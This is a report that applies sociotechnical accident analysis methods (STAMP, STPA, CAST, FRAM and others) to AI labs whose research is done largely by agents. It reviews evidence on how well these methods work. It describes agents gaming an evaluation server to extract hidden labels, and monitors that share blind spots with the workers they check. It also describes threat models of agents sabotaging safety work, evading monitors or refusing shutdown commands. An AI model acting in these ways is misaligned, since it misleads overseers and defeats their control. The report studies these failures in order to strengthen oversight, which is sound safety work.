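# Applying sociotechnical accident analysis methods to automated AI research pipelines

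## The methods and the research pipelines they are applied to

Sociotechnical accident analysis is a family of methods for finding out how organisations lose control of hazardous technology. Safety engineers and human factors researchers (who study how workers and machines work together) developed the methods for aircraft, reactors, railways and chemical plants, where investigators repeatedly found accidents they could not trace to one broken part or one careless operator. A sociotechnical system consists of people, organisations, rules and machines whose interaction determines what happens.

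AI companies have recently become systems of this kind in an unusual way. At some leading labs, AI agents (AI models that carry out long tasks on a computer with little help) write most of the code, and they also run experiments and check results. A lab has an automated research pipeline when agents do much of the work between an idea and a trained, tested model. Methods developed for cockpits and control rooms may help find the points where people lose control of such a pipeline, because they look beyond broken parts. But they were developed for systems whose human controllers could more or less keep pace, and that may not be true of these pipelines.

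"Losing control" needs a definition narrow enough to test. For AI that a lab uses internally, *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) says that people have lost control when they can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the changes that AI makes to code, infrastructure, evaluation or deployment in time to prevent serious harm. The time limit matters because a stop button that takes effect after an hour does not control a process that does its damage in ten minutes.

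### STAMP and the control loop

Older hazard analysis methods break a system into parts. The analyst either lists the components, estimates how likely each one is to fail and combines the estimates, or draws a chain of failures and looks for places to put barriers. In a handbook for practising engineers, Leveson and Thomas (2018) explain that this works only if components operate independently, behave the same alone as they do in the whole system, and have no feedback loops between them. These assumptions were accurate enough for electromechanical equipment, but they fit software and people badly.

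One of their examples is the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft whose software had to shut down the descent engines at the moment of landing. Sensors in the legs detected touchdown, but they also normally produced false signals when the legs unfolded, and nobody had written this into the software requirements. The software interpreted the false signals as a landing and cut the engines 40 metres above the surface. It is hard to name the component that failed, because the sensors behaved as expected and the software met its requirements.

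STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, generalizes from cases like this to claim that accidents come from inadequate control, even where no part has failed. It treats safety as "a dynamic control problem rather than a failure prevention problem", in the handbook's words. Failed parts still count as causes, and the analyst treats them the same way as bad requirements, missing information, conflicting instructions and management pressure. Limited evidence suggests that interactions matter among AI agents too. A study on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog found that teams of agents produced more effective solutions than single agents did, but less aligned ones, meaning less in keeping with what people want from them.

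The basic unit of a STAMP analysis is the control loop. A controller is any person, team or program that issues instructions or limits to something else. It has a process model, which represents the current state of the thing it controls, and a way of choosing actions based on that model. The controller sends control actions down to the controlled process, which may or may not change as intended, and feedback travels back up to update the process model. For example, an air traffic controller believes that two aircraft are converging, tells one of them to climb, and watches the radar to see whether it does.

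Any part of the loop can fail, but the most characteristic problem is a false process model, where the controller acts sensibly on a belief that does not match the world. The belief may be false because feedback was wrong, arrived late, had no channel designed for it, or was misread by the controller.

Real systems have many control loops, which analysts arrange into a control structure, a hierarchical map of controllers, their control actions and the feedback they receive. Authority runs from top to bottom. A component in the middle both controls and is controlled. For example, an aircraft's automation controls the brakes, and the pilots control the automation. The map shows functions rather than physical wiring, so a regulator's rule and an electrical signal can both appear as downward arrows. A downward arrow means only that a way of giving the instruction exists, not that the component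 below will obey. Analysts later examine what happens when the instruction does not arrive or has no effect.

### STPA, with an agent that launches training runs

STAMP by itself is a set of assumptions. STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is the hazard analysis that Leveson and her colleagues built on it. Analysts use it before an accident to work out how control of a system could become inadequate. It has four steps. Suppose a lab lets an agent launch training runs on its computing cluster, with a human researcher supervising.

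The analyst begins with losses, the outcomes that the people with a stake in the system find unacceptable. For the lab, one loss might be that staff no longer control their own infrastructure. From losses the analyst works back to hazards, which are states of the whole system that will lead to a loss if conditions around it are bad enough. Two will do here:

- H-1: The cluster trains a model outside the limits that staff have approved.
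- H-2: A model with a known fault stays in use inside the lab.

Neither hazard includes a cause such as "the agent misbehaves" or "the researcher is tired". Leveson and Thomas insist on this because an analyst who writes a cause into the hazard will stop looking for others. Inverting each hazard gives a constraint, such as "the cluster must train models only within approved limits". A further constraint is that if a run goes outside those limits, someone must detect it and stop it before it does harm.

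The analyst next maps the control structure. The researcher controls the agent, the agent controls the cluster's job scheduler, and the scheduler controls the run. The analyst then identifies what each controller is responsible for, what information it needs, and what feedback could supply that information. This step can expose a flaw before the main analysis starts. For example, the researcher is responsible for stopping runs that go outside the limits, and so has to know which runs exist. If that information comes only from the agent's summaries, the researcher cannot learn of a run that the agent leaves out. Sending the scheduler's records directly to the researcher as well would fix this.

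In the third step the analyst goes through every control action and asks when it would be unsafe. An unsafe control action is one that leads to a hazard because it is missing, wrong, mistimed, or stopped too soon or applied too long. The handbook's authors say that these four types are provably complete. For the agent's power to run a training job, they might look like this:

| Type of unsafe control action | Example | Hazard |
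|---|---|---|
| Missing | The agent does not start a corrective run after staff find a fault in a model that other agents are using | H-2 |
| Wrong in the circumstances | The agent starts a run on data that staff have not cleared | H-1 |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The agent starts a run before the check of its code has finished | H-1 |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The agent keeps a run going after it has used up its approved computing budget | H-1 |

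Each entry states the circumstances that make the action unsafe, because starting a run is usually harmless. It has to describe the actual circumstances rather than the agent's beliefs about them. "The agent starts a run that it wrongly believes staff have approved" would be incorrect here, because a false belief is a cause, and causes belong to the fourth step.

That last step produces loss scenarios, the causal paths that explain how an unsafe control action or a hazardous state comes about. For example, the agent might train on uncleared data because the approval on file covers an older version of the dataset, or the researcher might fail to act on a correct alert because they are busy with a dozen others. A hazard can also arise when every decision is correct. For instance, the researcher might order a stop and the scheduler might end the main job, but copies of the work that the agent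 had passed to other agents keep running.

STPA shows where a time limit is needed but does not supply the number. In the handbook's worked example, an aircraft's automatic brake must engage within "TBD seconds" of touchdown, and the engineers fill in the number later from what they know about runways and landing speeds. An analyst of the AI lab has to fill in a similar blank for intervention latency, the time from the start of a dangerous activity until a control action takes effect on it, but nobody has comparable data for training runs.

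### CAST, AcciMap, FRAM and HFACS

CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory) is the STAMP method for investigating an accident that has already happened, such as the one at OpenAI in July 2026. Investigators use it to find out why the controls in place did not prevent the loss. They first gather the basic facts: the system's boundary, the hazard, the events, and the questions that the events raise. They then draw the control structure as it stood at the time. Third, they work out what each controller was responsible for, what it did, and why that seemed reasonable given the information it had. Fourth, they look across the whole structure for flaws that no single controller explains, such as poor coordination or safeguards that had weakened over the years. Finally, they write recommendations and a plan for checking that these are carried out. CAST does not assign blame, because concluding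 that "the operator made a mistake" tends to end an inquiry before investigators have found out why the mistake happened.

AcciMap goes back to the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, who argued in 1997 that competition and workload gradually push organisations towards the edge of safe operation. Investigators use it to find which decisions, at which level of society, created the conditions for an accident. They draw a diagram with six levels: government policy and budgets; regulators and industry associations; company management, together with local government planning; technical and operational management; the physical events and what people did; and equipment and surroundings. They place each cause on its level and draw arrows between causes. For example, three or four arrows may connect a budget decision near the top to a missing alarm at the bottom.

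FRAM (Functional Resonance Analysis Method), developed by Erik Hollnagel, starts from work that goes well and examines how ordinary variation in linked activities can combine into a bad outcome. The analyst describes each activity, or "function", by six aspects. For the function "review a code change", the input is the change, and the output is an approval or a refusal. A precondition is that the automatic tests have passed. The reviewer's attention is a resource, the review policy is the control, and the release deadline is the time aspect. The output of one function feeds an aspect of another, so variation in one can affect the next. For example, the tests might be slightly less thorough in a week when the reviewer is hurried and the deadline is closer than usual. Together, these variations can let through a fault that would have been caught if only one of them had occurred. Carlucci and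 colleagues chose FRAM for an AI lab because it can show hazards that build up gradually, without any discrete failure of control. They paired it with STPA and with STECA, a STAMP method that looks for gaps in a document describing how a system is meant to be run.

HFACS (Human Factors Analysis and Classification System) is the method most like a checklist. Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann, two American aviation psychologists, developed it from work on military flying accidents to classify the human failings that lead to an accident and the conditions behind them. Its four levels are unsafe acts, which include errors and deliberate violations; preconditions for those acts, such as fatigue or poor communication; unsafe supervision; and organisational influences, such as staffing and culture. Because every investigator picks from the same list, a safety office can count causes across hundreds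 of accidents. Leveson and Thomas class HFACS among the techniques that treat accidents as chains of failures, the model that STAMP was meant to replace. The HFACS categories were also designed for humans. An agent does not get tired, and it is unclear what would count as a "violation" by a program that pursues its score in a way nobody had thought to forbid.

### The stages of an automated research pipeline

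Work in an AI lab passes through roughly six stages: someone proposes an idea, writes the code, trains a model, evaluates it, reviews the result and merges accepted work into the lab's shared code or products. An experiment that Anthropic announced in April 2026, in *Automated Alignment Researchers*, shows who or what controls each stage once agents take over. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes the experiment in full.

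The agents worked on weak-to-strong supervision. People may one day have to supervise models more capable than they are, and researchers imitate that situation by letting a small, weak model label the training data for a stronger one. They measure success as the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (strong model trained on weak labels − weak model) ÷ (strong model trained on correct labels − weak model)

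Each term is a test score. A PGR of 0 means that the student did no better than its teacher, and 1 means that training on the weak labels worked as well as training on correct ones. Two of the authors spent seven days tuning four known methods on a set of chat preferences and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 within five days, using a total of 800 agent-hours, which cost about $18,000.

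At the proposing stage, people remained at the top of the hierarchy. They picked the problem and the measure, and gave each agent a loosely worded direction in which to explore its own ideas. Without these directions, the agents soon converged on a few approaches and scores rose more slowly. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in his newsletter Import AI (2026) that proposing research directions was the only meaningful role a human played in the work.

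For coding, each agent had a sandbox (a closed-off computing environment), basic tools and some starting code. The agents posted findings to a shared forum and could download one another's code. Nobody prescribed an order of work. In earlier trials, the agents did worse with a fixed sequence of planning, coding, small tests and full training than with no workflow at all. This result is awkward for a safety analyst because a fixed sequence gives people natural points to stop and inspect the work, and removing it improved performance. The remaining controls over coding were the sandbox's isolation and the choice of tools.

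The agents could also train models whenever they chose, using models small enough for each run to take under two hours. People could use a dashboard to follow experiments and start new ones. The important logs were kept outside the sandboxes so that no agent could delete them by accident.

A program controlled the evaluation. The researchers removed the correct labels from the sandboxes, and agents sent their predictions to a remote server, which returned a score. Agents could submit without limit, and some of them used the scores to recover labels. If a question has two possible answers, an agent can submit its predictions twice, changing only that answer, and see which version scores higher. These agents estimated which five test examples they were least sure of and extracted those labels. On a coding dataset, they bypassed both the weak teacher and the strong student by writing and running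 tests to find out which solutions were correct.

The authors had predicted none of these tricks. When they patched the environment, the agents found others. Capping submissions helped only when the cap was severe, at around ten over hundreds of hours of work. In STAMP's terms, this is the same kind of failure as the Mars lander's: the server returned accurate scores, the sandbox held, and the agents raised the score they were told to raise. The flaw was in the people's process model, in which a higher score meant a better method.

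Human reviewers caught the cheating. They report that checking the agents' ideas took far less time than coming up with them would have, though they expect agents to produce ideas that are hard to verify if labs keep rewarding only outcomes.

Humans also handled merging. The researchers tried one of the agents' better methods, which had scored a PGR of 0.78, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It gained half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect that they elicited the larger model's judgments poorly and that the method itself may be sound. The score of 0.97 comes from one dataset that the agents could query without limit. The method behind that score also worked on mathematics and coding data, which is decent evidence that the agents found something real, but it doesn't show that the method would work in production.

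A lab's everyday code goes through a similar process with more checks. Carlucci and colleagues described a typical frontier lab using public documents and some assumptions. In their description, a person ordinarily reviews agent-written code before it is added to the codebase, and usually has to approve any command not on a permitted list. Automated monitors track the agents' activity, and people examine a minority of cases in depth.

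### One model as worker, monitor and reviewer

In a follow-up from August 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Yueh-Han, Wen and Kirchner moved another stage over to agents. They set teams of five agents, each running on Claude Opus 4.8, to work on faults such as deception and sycophancy in small models. Before training anything, each agent had to write a short paper describing its method. The system then froze the paper so that the agent could not rewrite its reasons after seeing the result. One monitor read the code and approved it only if the method used no test data and did not copy behaviour from a stronger model. Another monitor compared the paper with the code. Any edit to the code cancelled the approval, and a separate evaluator scored only approved methods.

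The monitor that approved the code was also Claude Opus 4.8. A lab can have ordinary reasons for using the same model to write and check code. The agents produced far more methods than a person could check by rerunning them, and an agent cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers paid their human experts $150 an hour. The model that wrote the code is often the best code reader available to the lab.

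A lab can run many copies of one model, each with its own instructions and permissions. One copy, the worker, writes a training method. Another, the monitor, checks the method for cheating, and a third grades the answers of the resulting model. A control structure diagram correctly shows these as three boxes, because it represents functions. In a diagram of air traffic control, the pilot and the controller are also separate boxes, but they are two people with different training and information, and safety depends on that difference even though the diagram doesn't record it. Copies of one model may share blind spots, so a shortcut that the worker treats as legitimate may well get past the monitor too. An analyst applying these methods to a lab therefore has to record which boxes run on the same model, because the standard diagram doesn't show this.

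Some of the follow-up's safeguards do not depend on the monitor's judgment. The operating system blocks the agents from accessing the final test data, and approval covers only the exact code that was reviewed.

The follow-up also bears on the human role that Clark singled out. Yueh-Han and colleagues gave the agents in 30 runs a starting idea from an experienced safety researcher and let the agents in 30 others choose their own. The two groups performed about equally well, whereas assigned directions had helped a great deal in the April experiment. The later agents ran on a newer model and began with a shared survey of the literature, so the two results may not conflict. Still, if human directions stop improving results, a lab loses one practical reason to keep a person at the top of the loop, and would need to keep one there for the sake of control.

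### How much of the work agents do, and a proposal for minimum safeguards

The best recent figures come from Anthropic's prospectus for its stock market listing, which the company amended at the start of November 2026. Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September, according to Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026). From July to September, the average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. *Claude writes 80% of its code, calls for AI pause* (Stan, 2026) put Claude's share of production code at 80% in early June. At Google, AI generated 75% of new code by April 2026, up from 50% the previous autumn, with engineers approving the code (EconoTimes, *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*).

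These numbers cover only the coding stage, not how much of the proposing and evaluating is done by agents. Lines of code are also a poor measure of research, since agents may simply write longer programs. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes agents that run code themselves and hand hours of work to other agents, but it places a system that designs and builds its own successor in the future. The prospectus likewise describes people as still directing the development of models. The volume of code matters for control even when it overstates progress, because an engineer who could read everything that went in under their name in 2024 would now have some 45 times as much to read.

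Before this situation arrived, *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) had recommended four safeguards tied to two thresholds, following a two-day workshop with 20 participants from several countries. A lab crosses the lower threshold when losing its AI agents would reduce its productivity more than laying off half its engineers and researchers. The paper argues that by then the lab should thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how its systems are trained and tested, and have tools that detect agents seriously misusing computing power, for instance by starting unauthorised training runs. The upper threshold is the point where agents could reach catastrophic capabilities within about a year, with little computing power and little human help. Before that point, a lab should be ready to inform its home government rapidly of potentially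 catastrophic risks, and have security strong enough to keep people and AI systems from stealing its critical software.

The list reflects worries about sabotage and unauthorised use. An agent with goals of its own might falsify the results of a safety experiment, plant something in training data, or use computing power meant for one project to work on evading its monitors. Clymer and his co-authors add that developers should not rely on AI systems to assess safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust those systems. The monitor in the follow-up experiment is a small, low-stakes example of the practice they warn about.

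The proposal does not use STAMP's vocabulary but translates easily into it. The people in charge must understand how systems are trained and tested, which is a requirement on their process model. Detecting misuse requires feedback. Disclosure adds a feedback channel from the company to a controller above it, and security constrains what may cross the system's boundary. An STPA analyst would want to add time limits to the recommendation on misuse, which calls for detection and a plan to restrict or shut down the agents involved but does not specify how soon either has to happen.

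Anthropic seems likely to have passed the lower threshold, but this is hard to confirm from outside because the definition compares losses of productivity, while the published figures measure the amount of code. A related threshold in the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for handling more capable models, concerns dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. Anthropic warns in its prospectus, Europa Press reports, that it could reach this threshold imminently. It also warns that the data for judging the pace of progress arrive with a delay, so it may not recognise a sharp acceleration until after it has happened.

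## How well the methods have worked in other industries

Researchers have published many analyses that use these methods, but far fewer tests of whether the analyses are any good. They have mostly tested reliability, which is how consistently analysts working separately reach the same findings, and validity, which is how accurate the findings are. Validity is harder to establish because nobody has a complete list of an accident's true causes to compare the findings with.

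### Different analysts, same accident

*Four studies, two methods and one accident* (Filho, Jun and Waterson, 2017) compares two AcciMap studies and two STAMP studies of the 2014 sinking of the South Korean ferry Sewol. It covers their procedures, level of detail, causal factors and recommendations. A journal paper by the same researchers, *Four studies, two methods, one accident* (Jun, Waterson and Filho, 2018), reports that the overlap in causal factors was 65% between the two STAMP studies, 38% between the two AcciMap studies, and as low as 8% between the two methods.

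Jun and colleagues suggest that a more structured method produces more reliable analyses. This is plausible, since STAMP gives analysts a control structure to fill in and questions to ask about each controller. But each figure comes from only one pair of studies, which might agree because the two teams had similar training or relied on the same documents.

The 8% overlap is more troubling. The researchers treat it as a measure of validity because two sound methods should find the same causes. The low figure suggests that the choice of method decided most of what the analysts found. It doesn't show that either method is wrong, because analysts drawing an AcciMap look for decisions at each level of society, while analysts using STAMP look for gaps in control. The STAMP teams also recommended a wider range of changes at several levels, while the AcciMap teams mostly addressed the system as a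 whole.

*Systems thinking, the Swiss Cheese Model and accident analysis* (Underwood and Waterson, 2014) uses the 2007 train derailment at Grayrigg in northern England to compare AcciMap and STAMP with the model that Australia's transport safety investigators use. The Australian model is based on the Swiss Cheese Model, which pictures defences as slices with holes and accidents as happening when the holes line up. Critics consider the Swiss Cheese Model outdated, but Underwood and Waterson concluded that it still offers a systems view of accidents. They also concluded that STAMP may suit researchers better than working investigators, who have to balance thoroughness against time. The comparison is mainly useful as evidence of how practical the methods are, and a lab with a fast release schedule would face the same trade-off.

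Both comparisons involve only a handful of analysts. Hulme and Stanton report a much larger test in *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods*, in which 30 expert analysts spent 180 hours using AcciMap, CAST or a newer method called AcciNet. Across 360 comparisons of the resulting analyses, all three methods produced weak to moderate positive correlations. Agreement between different analysts was significantly higher with CAST than with the other two methods, which fits the Sewol result. The researchers found no meaningful difference between the methods in how closely analysts agreed with their own earlier work.

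The test allowed an average of six hours per analyst, but real investigations can take months. With more time, analysts might agree more or diverge further.

A companion study by Hulme, *Are accident analysis methods fit for purpose?*, tested the validity of the same three methods by comparing participants' results with an expert's analysis. All three received similar, moderate scores, which Hulme judged unsatisfactory. CAST was more reliable than the other two, in that its users agreed with one another more, but their results were no closer to the expert's.

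### More causes or the right causes

Researchers have run a similar test on STPA and two other methods for assessing risks in advance. STPA analysts identified the most risks, but reliability and validity were weak to moderate for all three methods. Advocates of STPA often cite the number of scenarios it finds, but a high count doesn't establish that an analysis is reliable or valid.

One of the other methods was Net-HARMS, which looks for risks in individual tasks and for new risks that arise when those interact. In Hulme's *Testing the Reliability and Validity of Net-HARMS*, the measure of agreement was the Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC. The researcher sorts every possible finding into one of four groups by comparing the analyst's list with a reference list. A hit (H) is on both lists, a false alarm (F) is only on the analyst's, a miss (M) is only on the reference list, and a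 correct rejection (C) is on neither. Then

MCC = (H × C − F × M) ÷ √[(H + F)(H + M)(C + F)(C + M)]

A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means that the analyst did no better than chance. Suppose an accident has 100 conceivable causes, of which an expert's reference list contains 20, and two invented analysts examine it:

| | Cautious analyst | Prolific analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Causes listed | 12 | 50 |
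| Hits | 10 | 16 |
| False alarms | 2 | 34 |
| Misses | 10 | 4 |
| Correct rejections | 78 | 46 |
| MCC | 0.58 | 0.30 |

The analyst with the longer list found more of the expert's causes but scored about half as well, because most of the list was wrong by the expert's standard. Whether the lower score matters depends on the job, since MCC treats false alarms and misses as equally bad. If an investigator wrongly blames 34 factors, the company will waste effort on them. An engineer looking for hazards in advance might reasonably prefer the long list, because a false alarm means some extra checking, while a miss may lead to the loss of an aircraft.

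The expert can also be wrong. A "false alarm" may be a real cause that the expert missed, and these methods are meant to find causes that experienced people miss. A moderate score therefore means that the analyst and the expert disagreed, and either could have been right.

Pooling several people's analyses seems to improve validity. In *Network hazard Analysis and Risk Management Systems risk assessment validation*, individual users of Net-HARMS did poorly when compared with an expert analysis, but validity improved significantly when the researchers combined the analyses within each group. An organisation that relies on one analyst probably gets much less from its method than it could.

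AcciMap also lacks a fixed list of causes. One analyst may write "production pressure" where another writes "unrealistic schedule", and a researcher then has to decide whether they agree. *Something for everyone* (2020) proposes a generic classification scheme for this reason, and notes that the lack of one also keeps investigators from combining results across incidents. Salmon, Hulme and colleagues (2020), in *The big picture on accident causation*, reviewed 23 published AcciMap analyses to see how consistent the networks of contributing factors are across industries, and recommended more education for analysts in systems thinking. Such a review can reveal patterns in what analysts put on their diagrams, but it would miss any factor that all the analysts overlooked. *Complexity theory in accident causation* (2020) used AcciMap to look for general features of accidents across many incidents,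 and ended by questioning whether the method could do this.

FRAM has even less of a record. As recently as 2022, Grabbe, Arifagic and Bengler wrote in *Assessing the reliability and validity of an FRAM model* that neither its reliability nor its validity had been formally tested, although it was among the most widely used methods of its type. They set out to assess both for a FRAM model of one driver overtaking another.

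### A blind test on certified aircraft

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sponsored a study that used real events as its reference, which is better than relying on an expert's opinion. *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) describes how about 20 specialists from the FAA, NASA, the European and Brazilian regulators and the UN's aviation agency learned STPA and applied it to real aircraft systems that had already passed the standard safety assessments. A separate team collected records of problems with the systems in service, and the specialists did not see the records until they had finished.

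One system was software that shuts down an engine stuck at high thrust, for instance when the pilots abandon a take-off. The obvious unsafe control action is shutting down an engine in flight. The software would do this only if it registered the aircraft as on the ground and the engine as stuck, so the analysts asked what feedback could cause it to do so.

*Regulator Evaluations of STPA in Aviation* (vanHoudt and Thomas, 2025) describes three ways the software could shut down both engines. One required two failures and another required one. The third could happen without any failure if pilots moved the thrust levers faster than usual in certain conditions.

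The service records contained two matching events. In 2016 the software caused both engines of an aircraft to flame out, which led to nothing worse than delays. It happened again in 2018, and that aircraft landed but was stuck on the runway because the crew couldn't restart the engines. Maintenance staff couldn't find the problem because no component had failed. According to vanHoudt and Thomas, the flaws behind both events exactly matched those the analysts had identified.

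This is the best evidence that STPA can find real, dangerous flaws that standard methods miss. But a regulator cannot tell from two matches how many of the other findings were false alarms, or how many real flaws the analysts missed. The study was also not fully independent, because its lead author, John Thomas, helped develop STPA and co-wrote its handbook. The study's bibliography also lists a 2014 workshop paper that applied STPA to the same type of engine software. The specialists were blind to the service records, but people around the project may have had a good idea where to look.

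The study's survey results are weaker evidence. When asked whether STPA would catch the problems behind the Boeing 737 MAX crashes more reliably than current practice, 69% of participants said yes, 6% said no and 25% gave no answer. These percentages fit a group of 16, so the 69% is probably 11 people. The participants also already knew what had gone wrong with the aircraft.

### Google's pilot

Google's experience is closer to an AI lab's because the systems are software. In a pilot that Google wrote up in 2021, two engineers spent five months part-time applying STPA to service reliability, the work of keeping online services running. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) quotes the write-up's central claim that the analysis "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents" if engineers had done it at the start.

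The claim is a judgement, made after the incidents, that an earlier analysis would have exposed the defects behind them. It is not a count of accidents prevented. The estimate could still be right, but a defect is much easier to recognise after it has caused an outage. Google would also have had to act on the warning in time, and companies do not fix everything their analysts report.

Google's later account, *The Evolution of SRE at Google*, which Falzone and Sloss published through USENIX in December 2024, gives no such count. Its main example is a real outage from 2021. A program at Google compared each internal service's use of computing capacity with its quota, and cut the quota if the service consistently used less. Because of faulty feedback, the program greatly underestimated how much capacity a critical service was using. It scheduled a cut and delayed it for several weeks so that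 people could object, but nobody had built a way to notify them. The cut went ahead and caused a significant outage.

In *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google*, Holthaus describes what appears to be the same incident and gives the delay as 30 days. Anyone overseeing a fast-moving AI agent is likely to have far less time to intervene, and even 30 days was useless without feedback. Google's engineers say they often find that developers design the path for commands carefully but give much less thought to the path by which information returns.

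The USENIX article also reports that STPA has uncovered hundreds of scenarios in some of Google's most complex systems, and that staff fixed the problems before they led to outages. Each analysis took a few engineer-weeks. Klein (2025) goes further in *Mapping a Better Future with STPA*, saying that his team at Google has prevented major incidents, but he does not give a number. At least some of the scenarios would probably have occurred without the fixes. But others would never have happened or would have caused only a minor fault, so the number of scenarios is not a measure of how many incidents were prevented.

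How little effort the pilot took may also be misleading. John Thomas co-wrote the 2021 document, so the two engineers probably had access to one of the leading experts on STPA. When Google tried to spread the method through training, only about half of those who registered for a three-day workshop came, and Holthaus reports that most attendees never tried it on their own systems. Thomas and Van Houdt write that a project needs a qualified facilitator, typically someone with years of experience leading large STPA projects. An AI lab could hire such people, but it could not expect the same results if it only gave the handbook to two of its own engineers.

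### Why nobody has counted prevented accidents

No one has tested any of these methods by comparing accident rates with and without it, because serious accidents are too rare. If a typical company had one every ten years and a method halved that rate, researchers would need roughly 450 company-years of observation in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Over that time, they would expect about 45 accidents among companies without the method and 23 among companies with it.

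Even then, companies that choose a demanding safety method probably already take safety seriously, so a lower accident rate might have little to do with the method. Also, when engineers remove a hazard, there is no record of the accident it would have caused.

Outages are far more common than air crashes, so a company like Google is a promising place for a proper experiment. The company could apply STPA to a randomly chosen half of a large set of services, then compare outages between the two halves over the following two years. The result would be much more useful than another retrospective judgement.

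### Making judgement auditable

Defenders of these methods accept that they still depend on human judgement. Mylius acknowledges that STPA is qualitative, but argues that expert judgement may be the most appropriate tool for advanced AI, where data are sparse and the worst outcomes have no precedent to calculate from. He claims STPA's advantage is traceability. A reviewer can trace each loss scenario back to an unsafe control action, then to a hazard and a loss, and can revise the affected part of the analysis when the system changes.

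At the lab whose agent launches training runs, a reviewer could see that the analyst had considered the agent stopping a run too soon and had judged it harmless. The reviewer could then dispute that specific judgment. If the lab had instead held a workshop and written down whatever worried people, nobody could tell whether the group had dismissed the possibility or never thought of it.

This reply answers much of the objection about subjectivity, but it also weakens the claim made for the methods. A reviewer can spot an empty cell in a table of unsafe control actions, but will find it much harder to notice a controller that the analyst left off the diagram, because the table has no cell for it. Two analysts could leave complete and traceable records and still produce quite different lists, much as Hulme and Stanton's experts did. Traceability also protects outsiders only if the lab lets them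 see the analysis.

### Language models as analysts

STPA takes a lot of repetitive work because analysts must check every control action against four types of error and trace every resulting entry to its causes. Language models could save some of that effort, and Carlucci and colleagues used one to generate loss scenarios for an AI lab. Mylius argues that breaking the analysis into small, traceable tasks makes it easier to give parts of it to a model and check the results.

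Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, tested the idea using free software they had written and real STPA models built by engineers and researchers. They report that language models completed STPA tasks with high accuracy. This is encouraging for routine work, but human analyses are an unreliable standard for judging accuracy. Trained people using these methods agree with each other only weakly to moderately, so a language model could match one team's analysis and repeat all of its omissions.

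Mylius also cites a 2025 review by Graydon and Lehman, who concluded that engineers should treat model-written safety arguments as experimental until further research establishes their validity. Mylius expected reasoning models to become more reliable soon, and models have improved greatly since then. But even with better models, there is no answer key to check a hazard analysis against, and it is still hard to show that an analysis is complete, whether a person or a model wrote it.

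*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) proposes automating the checking as well, by having a language model validate its own hazard analysis with a second layer of STPA guided by written principles. Self-checking may well catch skipped steps and broken links. It is less likely to catch a hazard the model tends to overlook, just as a monitor may miss a worker's shortcut when both run on the same model. Pooling helped the users of Net-HARMS, presumably because different people missed different things, but it could help less with a hundred copies of one model, which may all miss the same thing.

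The FAA's blind test would be a good way to measure how well language models do, provided it used incidents that happened after the model's training data ended or that a company had never made public. The specialists could be kept from seeing the service records, but a model's training data may include reports of a well-known accident, and the model could then repeat the published cause instead of working it out.

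## What the methods assume about controllers, feedback and time

Analysts who agree may share a false assumption. For an AI lab, the most important assumptions are about what a controller can do. Anyone who draws a control structure assumes that the people and programs in it could keep the system safe if the design were right. Engineers formed that assumption while working on refineries, railways and cockpits, where it was usually true.

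### Four conditions for control

Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World*, which sets out STAMP in full, borrows four conditions from control theory. A controller needs a goal (in a safety analysis, the constraint it has to enforce), a way to act on the process, a model of the process, and a way to observe its state. Wahlström and Rollenhagen (2013), writing about nuclear power, give almost the same list, with a "preference function" in place of the goal. The conditions are therefore not specific to STAMP, and an investigator who draws an AcciMap and then recommends closer supervision relies on them too.

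Human controllers usually adopt the goal of their job. A pilot, for example, wants to land safely, partly because a crash would endanger the pilot too. When people neglect safety, Leveson looks for the reasons in budgets, competition and badly designed work, because she thinks most people are doing their best with the information they have. An AI agent gets its goal from training and instructions, and its developers can't directly inspect what goal it has ended up with. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI Systems* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) describes developers who want an AI to pursue X but reward it for something slightly different, and whose tests don't distinguish the two. If that AI is a monitor, it will enforce the wrong constraint, and the control diagram won't show the error.

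The goal condition is more of a problem when the agent is the controlled process. Control theory doesn't account for the goals of the process, because a process such as a boiler has none. Barrett and colleagues consider an AI that obeys a command only when the command doesn't interfere with its own aims, and another that understands the system's purpose better than its controller does and refuses a command that would cause a hazard. The person giving the command could be unable to tell these refusals apart. People's commitment to the goal may also weaken. A company that depends on its agents for revenue may see that it ought to shut them down but be unwilling to do it.

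A controller can act only if its commands arrive and have an effect. A stop button can halt one machine in one room, but it may stop only some of the processes an agent has started. Barrett and colleagues add that an AI might exploit the login system to treat its legitimate controller as an impostor. An agent acting as the controller poses the opposite problem, because it can issue more commands in an hour than people could check or reverse in a week.

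A person's model of a process comes from training and experience, which are useful only while the process stays roughly the same. An update to an AI can make an operator's model of it wrong overnight without changing anything on the operator's screen. Controllers who underestimate the AI will rely on safeguards that are too weak for it, and those who overestimate it will give it work it cannot do. Unlike a refinery, an AI agent may also have a model of its controller. For example, an agent that has read the lab's monitoring policy may know which of its actions people look at.

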